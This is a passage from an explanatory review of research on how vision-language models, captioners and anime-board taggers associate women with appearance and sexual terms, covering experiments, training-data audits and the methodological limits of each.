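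The researchers measured CLIP's associations with an embedding association test, which compares the vectors that CLIP produces for images and texts. For anger, one set of texts, A, contained phrases such as "angry person" and "angry woman". The other, B, contained the same phrases without "angry". For each image w, the association is

s(w) = (mean of cos(w, a) for all a in A) − (mean of cos(w, b) for all b in B)

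where cos is cosine similarity. A positive value means that the image is closer to the texts with the emotion than to those without it. Let X be the 20 photographs of angry women in shirts and Y the 20 of the same women in bras. The effect size is

d = (mean of s for X − mean of s for Y) / (standard deviation of s for X and Y together)

By the usual convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Suppose s averages 0.020 for the women in shirts and 0.005 for those in bras, with a standard deviation of 0.015. Then d is 1.0, a large effect, although the averages differ by only 0.015. Because these photographs are so uniform, a small but consistent shift in similarity is enough to produce a large d. The value of d measures how consistently clothing affects the association, but not how often it would change a caption.

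Wolfe and colleagues tested nine CLIP models, eight from OpenAI and one that other developers trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of web images and captions. Seven models associated strong anger significantly more with the women in shirts, with effect sizes from 0.70 to 1.37. Five did the same for strong sadness, with effect sizes from 0.51 to 1.61. The model trained on LAION-400M had the largest effect for both emotions.

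Happiness did not follow the same pattern, and most of its effects were not significant. One OpenAI model, ViT-L/14, associated strong happiness significantly more with the women in bras, with an effect of −1.08. That model also showed no significant effect for anger or sadness. The researchers suggest that smiling pictures may be so common online that CLIP treats happiness as normal, or that "happy" may reflect the pleasure of an imagined viewer. Neither explanation accounts for the large differences between models.

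The researchers made heat maps of the areas that most affected CLIP's match between a photograph and a phrase such as "a photo of a happy person". The average maps covered only the face when the women wore shirts, but both the face and chest when they wore bras. The women's expressions were meant to be the same in both conditions, so uncovering the chest shifted part of the model's response from the face to the chest, even for a phrase about emotion.

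Clothing also affected captions. The captioner Antarctic Captions uses CLIP to choose words and short phrases that match an image, a language model to turn them into sentences, and CLIP again to rank the results. Wolfe and colleagues used it to generate 1,000 candidate captions for each photograph and counted words such as "angry", "frown", "crying" and "smiling" that matched the woman's intended emotion. These words occurred less than half as often for the women in bras. Words for anger occurred less than once per 1,000 captions for angry women in bras.

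One reason may be that captions are short. A bra is unusual enough in a portrait to be worth mentioning, and that may leave no room for the woman's mood. This could account for some of the difference in captions, but not for the association test result, because that test generates no sentences. The counts also include all the candidate captions, while a user would normally see only the highest-ranked one. The paper does not count words for breasts or attractiveness, but it quotes the caption "A woman that models for men in a bra on a floor", which adds male viewers and a floor to a studio portrait.

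These findings don't directly concern neutral headshots, which leave out the chest and show people in ordinary clothes, and so lack the contrast that produced the effects. The database also has no pictures of men, so the experiment compares two ways of dressing women and cannot show whether CLIP would respond differently to a shirtless man.

Another of the researchers' tests compared clothed women with clothed men. They collected photographs of scientists, doctors and chief executives from Google Images, with 20 women and 20 men for each profession, and excluded sexually suggestive pictures. One set of texts named the profession, and the other contained phrases such as "person to kiss" and "person to undress". Relative to the professional phrases, the sexual phrases were significantly closer to the women's photographs than to the men's in eight of the nine models for chief executives, seven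 for doctors and three for scientists.

The score s is a difference between two similarities, so a woman's photograph can score higher because it is closer to "person to kiss" or because it is further from "chief executive officer". The published effect sizes do not separate the two, and only the first would be a sexual association in the ordinary sense. The second would be a problem in a search engine for executives, but it gives no reason to expect sexualised words in a caption.

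### The same face with a beauty filter

In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) changed the attractiveness of real faces while keeping the person the same. They used 462 headshots from two standardised sets, the Chicago Face Database and FACES, which covers a wider range of ages. They also used a version of each headshot with a beauty filter from a popular selfie app, for a total of 924 images. People had earlier rated 96.1% of the faces as more attractive with the filter and none as less attractive. The filter did not significantly change how they perceived gender or race.

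Seven open models answered 91 two-choice questions about each picture, such as whether the person was confident or insecure, or a doctor or a nurse. Since the order of the options can affect a model's answer, the researchers used four arrangements of each question and ran each arrangement three times. They then compared the answers for the original and filtered faces.

On average, the filter significantly changed the answers to 83.8% of the questions. For questions that paired a positive trait with a negative one, the figure was 92.6%, and the answers nearly always shifted towards the positive trait. The effect was stronger for women's faces than for men's in all seven models. In five of them, the filter also increased the differences between the answers for women and men.

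These percentages count the questions on which answers differed detectably, not the share of answers that the filter changed, which could be much lower than 83.8%. With 462 faces in each group, even a small shift can be detectable. A choice between two options, like a forced guess about gender, is also only weak evidence of what a model would write in a caption.

The experiment still shows that these models respond to small changes in a face when the rest of the headshot is the same. They may be responding to something other than beauty, because filters of this kind typically smooth the skin, and some add what looks like makeup. If the filter altered women's faces more than men's, that could explain part of the stronger effect for women.

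The same pairs would work well for an audit of descriptors. If a captioner wrote "attractive" or "smooth skin" for the filtered faces of women but not for those of men, the choice of photographs could hardly explain the difference. However, Gulati and colleagues left out GPT-4 and similar services because the terms of use of both face databases forbid sending their pictures to language models through a company's API. An auditor of a commercial captioner would need other headshots or special permission.

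### Backgrounds, objects and colours

Most tests of gender bias use ordinary photographs of different people. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, argue that such tests partly measure how models react to everything else in the picture. They examined four widely used collections, including a version of COCO with gender labels, and trained programs to guess a person's gender from one kind of incidental information at a time. Programs given only a list of the objects in the picture guessed correctly 71% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Those given only the background, with the person blacked out, guessed correctly 58% to 66% of the time. The figure was 56% to 68% for programs given the picture shrunk to eight by eight pixels, which leaves little but patches of colour.

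They then altered these features and measured the bias again. For models that answer questions, the bias score was the share of men's pictures for which the model answered "yes" to a question such as "Is this person selfish?", minus the share of women's. If M is the score on the original pictures and M′ the score on the altered ones, the sensitivity is

Δ = 100 × |(M − M′) / M|

Blacking out 10% of the objects changed the score of one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by an average of 20%. Slightly blurring the background of the COCO pictures changed it by 166%. Changes in brightness usually had little effect. Changing objects in one collection moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased model to the second most biased.

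The largest percentages may overstate the effect. If the gap between the shares of men and women for whom a model answers "yes" grows from 2 to 5 percentage points, the sensitivity is 150%. If it grows from 20 to 23 points, the sensitivity is only 15%, although the increase is also three points. Hirota and colleagues excluded gaps below half a percentage point for this reason, but a gap of one point can still easily double. The change in rankings is better evidence for their argument, since an auditor may well use such a ranking to recommend a model.

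The objection applies fully to the photographs of professionals that Wolfe and colleagues collected from Google Images. For example, if more of the male executives sat behind large desks, the desks could make their pictures closer to "chief executive officer". The objection also applies to captioning studies that use web photographs. It hardly affects the comparisons of women in shirts and bras or of original and filtered faces, because both use the same people in controlled settings. The generated work scenes are an intermediate case, because their backgrounds are nearly constant but the researchers controlled them through a generator rather than a camera.

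Hirota and colleagues do not think anyone can build a collection free of incidental differences. There are too many features to label and balance, and removing everything that correlates with gender could also remove useful information. For example, an auditor who left out every woman with visible lipstick would have a better balanced set of photographs but could no longer test whether the captioner mentions lipstick fairly.

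Their remedy is to report each bias score together with its sensitivity to altered features. They would trust a model with a gap of 0.05 and an average sensitivity of 10% more than one with a gap of 0.03 and a sensitivity of 50%. They also suggest a combined score:

β = bias × (1 + α × Δ)

Here Δ is a fraction, and α is the weight the user gives to stability. With α at 1, the two models score 0.055 and 0.045, so the less stable model still looks better. The formula matches the researchers' example only if α is above 2. Reporting the two numbers separately avoids this problem.

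An audit of captions could use the same idea by blurring the backgrounds, generating the captions again and recalculating the mention rates. Neutral headshots have little background to blur, but lighting should be tested separately. Hirota and colleagues found that brightness had little effect on yes-or-no answers about character, but a caption that mentions "oily skin" could depend on a single reflection on the forehead.

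### Stereotypes in the generated pictures

An image generator can add differences that the experimenter didn't ask for. If Stable Diffusion associates young women with lipstick, changing "old man" to "young woman" in a prompt may also add lipstick. A captioning model that then writes "rouged" or "make-up" is describing what the image shows, so part of the difference between the descriptions comes from the generator.

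There is good reason to suspect that Stable Diffusion sexualises women more than men. In a separate experiment, Wolfe and colleagues prompted it for pictures of an 18-year-old girl, and an automatic detector classed 42% of them as sexualised. For the same prompt about a boy, the figure was no more than 9%. The work scenes in SocialCounterfactuals have more detailed prompts and a fixed layout, which probably reduces the problem, but women could still be shown with lower necklines or tighter shirts.

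The word lists for tattooed women include "topless", "half-naked" and "bare-breasted", and one model's list for tattooed men includes "shirtless". The captioning models may have invented the nudity, or Stable Diffusion may have removed clothes to make room for tattoos. "Busty" is ambiguous in the same way. It could be accurate here, because a work scene can show the chest and a generator asked for an obese woman may draw a large chest. In a caption of a headshot, the word would be a fault whatever the generator had done.

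*Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* acknowledges that its generated images may contain biases. The researchers also tested the open models on 4,934 real photographs. The most toxic texts again tended to be about Black people, so the image generator can't be the only cause of that pattern. But the photographs had labels only for gender, race and age, so they can't be used to check the results for body type, and the researchers compared toxicity scores rather than words about breasts or makeup.

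Checking a few hundred sets of generated pictures for visible makeup, necklines and chest size could settle much of this without new experiments. If the women in a set wore lipstick and the men did not, "make-up" would be a true but possibly unequal description. If nobody wore makeup, the word would have to come from the model.

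## Studies of web captions and face labels used for training

### How an association becomes a word

The experiments with generated work scenes and beauty filters show that models respond differently to different people, but not where they learned to do so. The training data is an obvious possible source. A captioner learns from pictures paired with text, often alt text scraped from web pages, and the people who write this text do not describe only what the picture shows. For example, a pornographic site may put a description of a woman's body beside a thumbnail of her face. The description may be true, since the writer may have seen more of her than the thumbnail shows.

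Training turns these habits into probabilities. Suppose N training pictures look the same to the model, and k of their captions contain a certain word. If the model gives the word a probability of q, the training loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −k × ln(q) − (N − k) × ln(1 − q)

The loss is smallest when k / q = (N − k) / (1 − q), which gives q = k / N. A model that fits its data well therefore gives the word a probability equal to its share of the captions for similar pictures, whether or not those pictures show what the word describes.

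In an invented example, a model's training data includes 10,000 headshots that it cannot tell apart from the picture of the woman in the grey sweater. Of these, 9,000 come from ordinary pages, and none of their captions mention chest size. The other 1,000 come from pornographic sites, and 200 of their captions call the woman pictured "busty". The word appears in 2% of all the captions, so the model learns to give it a probability of about 2% for the woman in the grey sweater, although her chest is outside the frame. If only 100 of 10,000 similar pictures of men come from pornographic sites, and two of their captions mention a large chest, the figure for men is 0.02%.

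How often a user then sees the word depends on decoding, the procedure that uses the model's probabilities to choose each word. Suppose 9,500 of the women's captions begin "A woman", and the other 500 have one adjective before "woman": "busty" in 200, "young" in 150, "smiling" in 100 and "blonde" in 50. A captioner that always picks the most likely word will begin with "A woman" and never write "busty". But if a request for more detail makes it start with an adjective, "busty" becomes the most likely choice. The table shows the probability of each adjective at three temperatures.

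| Temperature | Busty | Young | Smiling | Blonde |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, which makes the most likely word even more likely. At zero, if the most likely adjective occurred in 2% of the captions, it appears every time the captioner uses an adjective.

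*Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* reports a similar exaggeration with real data. The researchers trained a classifier on celebrity photographs from CelebA and used it to rank other CelebA pictures by how well they matched a label. About a third of the pictures labelled "Smiling" showed men, but the 50 highest-ranked pictures all showed women. Women made up 39% of the pictures labelled "Receding Hairline" but 12% of the top 50. Ranking pictures differs from choosing words, but in both, taking only the highest scores can turn a moderate imbalance into a large one.

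### Sexual text beside ordinary pictures

LAION-400M contains about 414 million pairs of images and alt text from the web. Developers have used it to train CLIP models, including the one that showed the largest effects in the comparison of women in shirts and bras. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined the collection soon after its release and found that its search page returned pornographic images for ordinary words such as "big", "aunty" and "mummy".

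The search page used CLIP to find matching images, so CLIP's own associations could have caused these results. The researchers therefore also searched the text directly. For three words, including "Desi" (a word for South Asian people and culture), they counted how many matching entries had at least one of seven terms, such as "porn", "sex", "hot" and "adult", in the caption or web address.

| Word in caption | Captions | With a listed term | Of these, marked unsafe in the collection |
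|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34%) | 164 (1.4%) |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16%) | 273 (9.9%) |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28%) | 918 (8.6%) |

The percentages are rough because "hot" and "adult" have non-sexual uses, and if the search also matched parts of words, it would have counted "photo" because it contains "hot". The researchers also give no figures for comparable words about men, such as "Latino". Still, the last column suggests that a developer who relied on the collection's own safety marks, which CLIP had also produced, would have missed most of any sexual material there.

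Birhane and colleagues repeatedly found harmless pictures whose captions contained sexual or offensive terms, often alongside an accurate description, but they did not count them. This finding is the closest to the headshot problem, because a captioner could learn from such pairs to write "busty" about a picture of a face. A filter that checks only images would keep these pairs.

LAION-400M's makers used CLIP to calculate the cosine similarity between each image and its text, and dropped pairs that scored below 0.3. To show how this could go wrong, Birhane and colleagues tried two captions on a well-known portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. The filter would have dropped the caption that called it a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag, which scored 0.28, but kept the one that described "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" with the flag, which scored 0.31.

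The researchers attribute this to gender bias in CLIP, but the comparison doesn't isolate that bias because the second caption also mentions the smile and the orange jumpsuit, both visible in the picture. Comparing "a smiling astronaut in an orange jumpsuit" with "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" would have been a fairer test. The example does show that a caption with a false word can pass if the rest fits the picture well. "A busty woman with brown hair and a grey sweater" might pass for the same reason.

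### The people in LAION-400M

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) extended this work from a few search words to the people in the whole collection. The researchers could still download 376 million of the pairs. A detection program drew a box around every person it found, and the researchers discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high because programs could not reliably judge gender at that size. This left about 200 million boxes in 108 million images.

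To label perceived gender, the researchers had three vision-language models judge a sample of three million boxes. They then trained a classifier on 100,000 of these, nearly all with labels that all three models agreed on, and checked it against two people's judgements of 648 images. On these images, the classifier never confused men with women, though it sometimes assigned a gender where the people had chosen "unclear" or "mixed". The classifier labelled 42% of the boxes as showing men and 35% as showing women.

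Alt text for pictures of women was more positive than alt text for pictures of men. Of the captions that weren't neutral, the researchers classed 21% of those for women and 33% of those for men as negative. Pictures of men also appeared beside crime-related words 57% more often than their share of the collection would predict. Compliments about looks could explain part of the more positive scores for women, but the study doesn't report which words produced those scores.

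A hate speech classifier gave the opposite ranking, with more high scores for the alt text of women's pictures. Many of these scores came from sexual content. The classifier was trained to detect hatred of women and immigrants in particular, so it might miss equally hostile text about men. But the two results are compatible, since captions can be more flattering to women on average and also include more sexual text about them.

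To find themes associated with each group, the researchers used captions that a vision-language model, InternVL3-8B, had written for the 200 million boxes. They turned each caption into a vector and trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break such vectors down into recurring features. They matched each feature with the closest entries in a list of 2,392 topics, then calculated the pointwise mutual information between a group i and a topic t:

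PMI(i, t) = log[ P(i, t) / (P(i) × P(t)) ]

The score is zero if the topic is no more common for the group than chance would predict, and positive if it is more common. The published scores combine many versions of the calculation, so they are better for ranking topics than for estimating how much more common a topic is.

"Beauty pageants" was the highest-ranked topic for white women. The top 20 topics for Black women included "skin conditions" and "health and beauty product", and the top 20 for Latina women included "eating disorders" and "nutrition". None of the topics listed for the seven groups of women concerned breasts or pornography. Health was also a theme for some men, and "male impotence" ranked first for white men.

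Some of the topics look like mistakes, and a few may come from further comments on appearance. "Curling", "hoop (rhythmic gymnastics)" and "rings (artistic gymnastics)" all rank highly for Black women, and the researchers summarise the last two as sports. More likely, the captions mention curly hair, hoop earrings and finger rings, and the program matched them to the wrong topics. Reading the captions would show whether this is right.

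The themes come from machine-written captions, so they do not show what web writers put in the alt text. The absence of sexual topics therefore does not contradict Birhane and colleagues' findings. A captioner trained to write inoffensive captions would leave out the sexual text that surrounded a picture on the web, and might not describe visible sexual content.

### Captions that passed stricter filters

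Google Conceptual Captions, a collection of about 3.3 million web images with alt text, was filtered more than LAION-400M. Its makers removed pornographic images, checked the text for pornography and profanity, and replaced names with general words, such as "actor" for "Harrison Ford". In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) had three workers label the gender, age, activity and other properties of each of 35,347 people in 18,889 of the collection's images.

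Men made up 64% of the people and women 35%, a wider gap than in LAION-400M. Workers described 43% of the women as posing, compared with 21% of the men, and 5% of the women as doing sports, compared with 27% of the men. Women also looked happy more often than men (51% against 28%). A writer has little to describe in a picture of someone posing except the person, so the difference in posing alone could lead to more words about women's looks, though the study didn't count such words.

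Garcia and colleagues then tested OFA and ClipCap, two captioners trained on the collection. They removed words that reveal gender, such as "woman" and "his", from the captions and trained a program to predict the person's gender from the remaining words. Its predictions were correct 74.7% of the time for OFA's captions and 76.7% for ClipCap's, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy on the original web captions of the same pictures was lower by 2.0 percentage points in the OFA comparison and 2.7 in the ClipCap comparison.

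So most of the gender difference was already in the web captions. The researchers conclude that both captioners amplify it, but the evidence is weak. Repeated runs of the test varied by 3.7 points for OFA and 1.8 for ClipCap, so increases of 2.0 and 2.7 points could be due to chance. Some of the difference is also legitimate, because if more of the men are playing football, a caption that mentions it is more likely to describe a man. The list of removed words did not include "lipstick" or "beard", so either could have helped the program guess the person's gender, but the scores do not show which words it used.

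### How well the data predicts a model's associations

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* uses gender labels for all of LAION-400M to compare the data, word by word, with models trained on it. The comparison covers 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, the share of women was calculated from the captions that contained it and whose pictures showed only women or only men. If "nurse" occurred beside 800 pictures of women and 200 of men, its share would be 80%.

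They then measured how strongly CLIP associated each word c with women:

d(c) = (mean cos for women's pictures − mean cos for men's pictures) / (standard deviation of cos for all the pictures)

where cos is the cosine similarity between a picture and the word. A straight line through the 2,261 points accounted for between 57% and 71% of the variation in d, depending on which pictures they used to test the model. The fit was best with pictures from LAION-400M itself and weaker with two other sets, one of which consisted of faces. The pattern held for 12 CLIP models.

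For Stable Diffusion, the researchers generated up to 100 usable pictures of each category and counted the women. The share of women in the data predicted 63% to 64% of the variation in the share of women generated. Both versions tested had trained on parts of a larger LAION collection than the one studied, so the comparison assumes that gender patterns are similar in both collections.

The finding that data predicts "60–70%" of gender bias means that if a word occurs mostly beside pictures of women, a model trained on that data will usually associate that word with women more strongly than it does other words. It doesn't mean that 60% to 70% of biased captions come from the data, or that removing an imbalance from the data would remove that much bias.

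The result also concerns social roles more than looks. The researchers found a weaker relationship when they used a second list of 356 words, which has "Appearance" as one of its nine categories. They suggest this is because the list has more adjectives, which often describe things other than people. Using a parser to count only adjectives that describe people might give a better fit for appearance words.

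Separate evidence suggests that CLIP associates women with attractiveness. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* summarises a 2021 study by Dehouche, who had CLIP classify 10,000 generated portraits. The portraits to which CLIP gave a higher probability of being "Female" also tended to get a higher probability of being "Attractive". But OpenAI has never released CLIP's training data, so nobody outside the company can count how often "attractive" appeared beside pictures of women.

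Captioning models also tend to share associations. *Hide and Seek* (2026) measured how ten of them associated 79 visual concepts with masculine and feminine words. Nine associated a tie with masculine words, and the tenth, BakLLaVA, scored close to zero. The models could agree because they learned from similar web data, or because most people who wear ties in photographs are men, so their agreement doesn't show that they exaggerate the association.

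### Larger training sets and impressions of faces

*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, a study of 43 CLIP models, comes closer to an experiment on training data. Its most useful results come from 27 models that other researchers had trained, one for each combination of three network designs, three training lengths and three data collections. The collections contained 80 million, about 400 million and 2.3 billion image-text pairs. Differences in results between the collections therefore cannot be due to larger models or longer training.

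The researchers tested the models on 1,004 generated faces, each rated for 34 traits by at least 30 people. For each face, they subtracted CLIP's similarity to one description, such as "a photo of someone who is shy", from its similarity to the opposite one. They calculated how closely the ranking of faces by this difference matched the human ranking. The table gives the average correlations for some traits.

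| Trait | 80 million pairs | 400 million pairs | 2.3 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Cute | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Attractive | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Gay | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Smart | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Trustworthy | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Well-groomed | 0.11 | −0.04 | 0.12 |

The results for trustworthiness fit well with the abstract's claim that only the largest collection produces human-like impressions of traits a face cannot show. The claim overstates the result for sexuality, because models trained on 80 million pairs already had a correlation of 0.30 for "gay", and larger collections strengthened it. The correlation for intelligence, another trait a face cannot show, did not improve beyond 400 million pairs.

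Training on the largest collection made little difference for weight and attractiveness. The models' impressions of weight were already close to people's at 80 million image-text pairs, and their impressions of attractiveness stopped getting closer after 400 million. A developer therefore could not expect to avoid words like "attractive" by training on a few hundred million pairs instead of billions.

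Agreement among the raters was a much better predictor than training set size of how closely a model matched people's judgements. This is probably because captions form a consistent pattern when most writers see a trait in the same faces, while disagreements partly cancel out. However, the study tested how models rank faces, not how often captions mention attractiveness.

The collections also differ in more than size. The set of 80 million pairs is part of the largest collection, but LAION-400M is separate and has its own mix of text. In a follow-up to the first LAION audit, which the Mozilla Foundation (2023) announced, Birhane and other researchers compared the text of LAION-400M with that of the larger collection. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* reports that they used samples of 3.2 million and 12 million pairs and found hateful text more common in the larger collection.

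### Labels for faces

Some training data describes faces much more systematically than alt text does. CelebA has more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, each labelled yes or no for properties such as eyeglasses, makeup and attractiveness. An appendix to *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* gives the share of women among the pictures with each label. About 58% of all CelebA pictures show women, so the last column of the table uses that figure to estimate how much more often one gender receives the label than the other.

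| Label | Share of women | Estimated difference in labelling rates |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy Makeup | 100% (rounded) | Almost only women |
| Rosy Cheeks | 98% | Women about 35 times as often |
| Attractive | 77% | Women 2.4 times as often |
| Pale Skin | 76% | Women 2.3 times as often |
| Big Lips | 73% | Women 1.9 times as often |
| Bags Under Eyes | 29% | Men 3.4 times as often |
| Chubby | 12% | Men 10 times as often |
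| Double Chin | 12% | Men 10 times as often |

Some CelebA labels are more common for women and others for men. A model trained only on CelebA would associate women with makeup and attractiveness, and men with being overweight and having tired eyes. The choice of celebrities may partly explain this, since the collection could include many young actresses and a wider range of men. The "Attractive" label is harder to explain this way because it also reflects the labellers' taste.

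Unlike the tag vocabularies of anime image boards, CelebA has no label for chest size, so a captioner can't have learned "busty" from it. CelebA has no label for oily skin either, but an older set of labels for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of news photographs, includes "Shiny Skin", which, unlike "oily", describes only what is visible.

Some programs turn face labels into captions. Multi-Modal CelebA-HQ has ten such captions for each of 30,000 CelebA faces, generated by a grammar that combines the labels. In an invented example, a program of this kind might turn the labels "Attractive", "Heavy Makeup" and "Wavy Hair" into "This attractive woman has wavy hair and is wearing heavy makeup." The sentence presents the labeller's opinion that she is attractive in the same way as the visible facts about her hair and makeup.

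A program that writes captions from CelebA's labels will preserve their imbalance even if it treats women and men identically. If it mentions every label, it will call women attractive 2.4 times as often as men. A captioner trained on these captions will also learn to treat attractiveness as part of an ordinary description of a face, which may matter more than the ratio. A person describing a headshot could easily leave out attractiveness, but CelebA labels every picture as attractive or not.

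How much this affects current captioners is unknown. Thirty thousand faces is a small number compared with hundreds of millions of web images, but after the main training, developers often train a model on a small, carefully chosen set that can strongly affect its style. The developers of the leading commercial models publish too little about their training captions for outsiders to check whether any were made from face labels.

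### From correlation to cause

Models trained on LAION-400M cannot have caused the associations in it, because the data existed first. But the correlations between the data and the models do not show that web writers' choice of words caused the models' bias. An older CLIP model helped select the image-text pairs, so some of the associations in the data may come from that filtering. A model may also learn associations indirectly. If "pageant" often appears beside pictures of women, and "glamorous" often appears near "pageant", the model may associate "glamorous" with women even if that word seldom appears beside their pictures. The researchers did not include these indirect links in their calculation.

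Comparisons between models trained on different collections support the view that training data helps cause bias, but they also show that its effects vary. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* describes two such comparisons. Al Sahili and colleagues (2025) compared CLIP models of the same size and found more gender bias in the one trained on LAION-400M and more racial bias in OpenAI's, which was trained on about as many image-text pairs. Gender bias doubled when the training data was changed from LAION-400M to the collection of two billion pairs.

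In the other study, Birhane and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on the Chicago Face Database. When trained on the larger LAION collection, some large models became 65% more likely to label Black men as criminals, while some smaller models became less likely to. The same change in data can thus have opposite effects in different models, so a trial with one captioner would not show how others would be affected.

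The most direct test would be to train two copies of a captioner from scratch with the same pictures and settings but different captions. One would train on the original captions, and the other on the same captions without words for body parts that the picture does not show. Both would then caption the same headshots, and the difference in how often they mention chest size would measure the effect of those words. Researchers would need to repeat the training several times, because even copies trained on identical data differ somewhat by chance.

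No published trial appears to have compared filtered and unfiltered captions for words about bodies, makeup or skin. Conceptual Captions comes closest, but it has no unfiltered version, so nobody knows how much more its captions would have differed by gender without the filters.

In the invented example with "busty", if such a filter removed 90% of the pictures from pornographic sites, along with their captions, 20 captions with the word would remain instead of 200. "Busty" would then account for 6% of the adjectives before "woman", and "young" would be the most common. A captioner that always picks the most likely word would stop writing "busty", though the word would still be in its training data. One that picks words at random according to their probabilities would still use it occasionally.

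A filter for sexual content would miss most uses of "attractive" or "heavy makeup" because these words are inoffensive. Rewriting the captions could remove them, and several teams have already rewritten web captions on a large scale to make models more accurate. The rewriting program would need an explicit rule about appearance, or its own tendencies would replace those of the web writers. If it were more likely to mention women's makeup than men's beards, the next model trained on the new captions would learn to do the same.

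## Anime-board taggers used on photographs of real people

Taggers trained on Danbooru, a website for anime drawings, have a series of tags for breast size, and people who customise image generators have used these taggers to caption photographs. None of the tags printed in the audits of commercial taggers refers to a large chest.

### What the volunteers tag

Danbooru is an image board, where users upload pictures and tag them so that others can find them. *Danbooru2021* (Branwen and the Danbooru community, 2022), a copy of the site for machine learning research, has 4.9 million images and more than 162 million tags. Volunteers name the artist, the series and the characters, and describe what the drawing shows, such as long hair or a smile. The site allows pornography, and uploaders have to rate each picture. They rated about 10% as explicit and 15% as questionable.

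The file *selected tags* lists the vocabulary of an older Danbooru tagger and how many times each tag had been used. The table shows some of the tags about bodies, makeup and skin.

| Subject | Tags and number of uses |
|---|---|
| Breasts | breasts (2,219,013), large breasts (1,035,975), medium breasts (616,956), small breasts (311,408), huge breasts (131,108), flat chest (121,731) |
| Pectorals | pectorals (43,819), large pectorals (23,224) |
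| Build | muscular (73,706), curvy (24,555), plump (18,547) |
| Makeup | makeup (75,201), lipstick (42,410), eyeshadow (24,248), eyeliner (10,862) |
| Skin | shiny skin (96,542), pale skin (34,558), freckles (22,902) |

The four sizes from small to huge add up to 94% of the uses of "breasts". Volunteers who tag breasts therefore usually seem to add a size, and in about half of these cases the size is "large". (The figures are approximate because a drawing of several characters can have more than one size tag.)

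On Danbooru, the tag "breasts" is about 50 times as common as "pectorals", the nearest tag for a man's chest. The site has more drawings of women than of men, but that explains only part of the difference, because "1girl", the tag for a picture with one female character, is about five times as common as "1boy".

No Danbooru tag with more than 10,000 uses means "attractive", "pretty" or "oily skin", whereas Clarifai and Imagga returned several words for attractiveness in the headshot audits. Danbooru's tags are supposed to be fairly objective, and users put pictures with a more subjective theme in separate collections. "Large breasts" is a reasonable tag for a drawing by that standard, since anyone can see whether the artist drew them, but a headshot doesn't show the person's breasts.

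### How the taggers came to label photographs

Many people customise an image generator with an adapter, a small file that adds a new person, object or style without retraining the whole model. The most common kind is LoRA. Training an adapter requires captioned pictures, and people often use a program to write the captions because writing them by hand is slow.

sd-scripts, a collection of training programs, has a Danbooru-style tagger as its primary captioning tool. Its documentation suggests sentence captioners for photographs and tags for anime, because the generators that people use for anime have themselves learned from tags. Nothing stops a user from running the tagger on photographs anyway.

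*FaceChain* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a portrait generator from Alibaba that ran DeepDanbooru, an anime tagger, on face photographs uploaded by its users. The system then deleted tags for permanent features, such as eyes and lips, and added a phrase based on the gender and age that another program had predicted. For people between 20 and 40, the phrase was "a handsome man" or "a beautiful woman". For people over 40, it was "a mature man" or "a mature woman".

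This rule treats women and men alike, but the compliment is not a judgement of the individual face. The woman in the grey sweater would be "beautiful" if the program estimated her age at 39 and "mature" if it estimated 41. The developers wrote these words, and the tagger did not generate them.

### Tags in shared models

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) has the best evidence of how widely people use Danbooru tags. Wagner and Cetinic looked for training captions in the 40,000 most downloaded models on CivitAI, a site where users share adapters and complete image generators. Adapter files often record the words used in training and how often each occurred. One adapter, apparently for a fictional character, was trained on 108 images, 62 of which had the tag "breasts".

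Wagner and Cetinic could identify the captioning system for about 11,000 models. They report that more than 70% of adapters matched Danbooru's vocabulary and 14% matched CLIP Interrogator, which uses CLIP to compare a picture with a list of artists, art movements and other terms. That list contains no explicit sexual terms. Among models of real people, 42.6% included Danbooru tags.

To find sensitive words, the researchers arranged 35,559 Danbooru tags in a hierarchy based on the site's own tag groups. About half of the models with readable captions had at least one tag from the "sex" category on at least one training image, but this figure doesn't measure how much of the training text was sexual. The researchers didn't report separate rates for breast size, makeup or skin, or how many models of real people had sexual tags.

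The researchers inferred the captioning system from the text. Danbooru taggers produce short tags separated by commas, while CLIP Interrogator writes longer descriptions. If a model's text had fewer than five matches with either system, they marked the system as unknown. This method could go wrong in several ways:

- A person who typed Danbooru tags by hand would look the same as a tagger.
- Many Danbooru tags are ordinary words, such as "smile", "hat" and "dress", so five matches could come from another program.
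- Almost three quarters of the 40,000 models had no identifiable system, and their creators may have used different tools.

It is also unclear which models the percentages are based on. If they covered only models whose system was identified, the shares for the two systems should add up to about 100%, but 14% and "more than 70%" could leave as much as 16% unexplained. The gap is so large that Danbooru's vocabulary was probably still much more common than CLIP Interrogator's. The 42.6% is better read as the share of real-person models with Danbooru-style words in their captions than as the share whose creators ran a tagger on photographs.

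CivitAI later banned models of real people, but users still have the adapters they downloaded before the ban. According to reporting that Wagner and Cetinic cite, about 5,000 such models reappeared on another site, Hugging Face.

### Why a photograph can mislead the tagger

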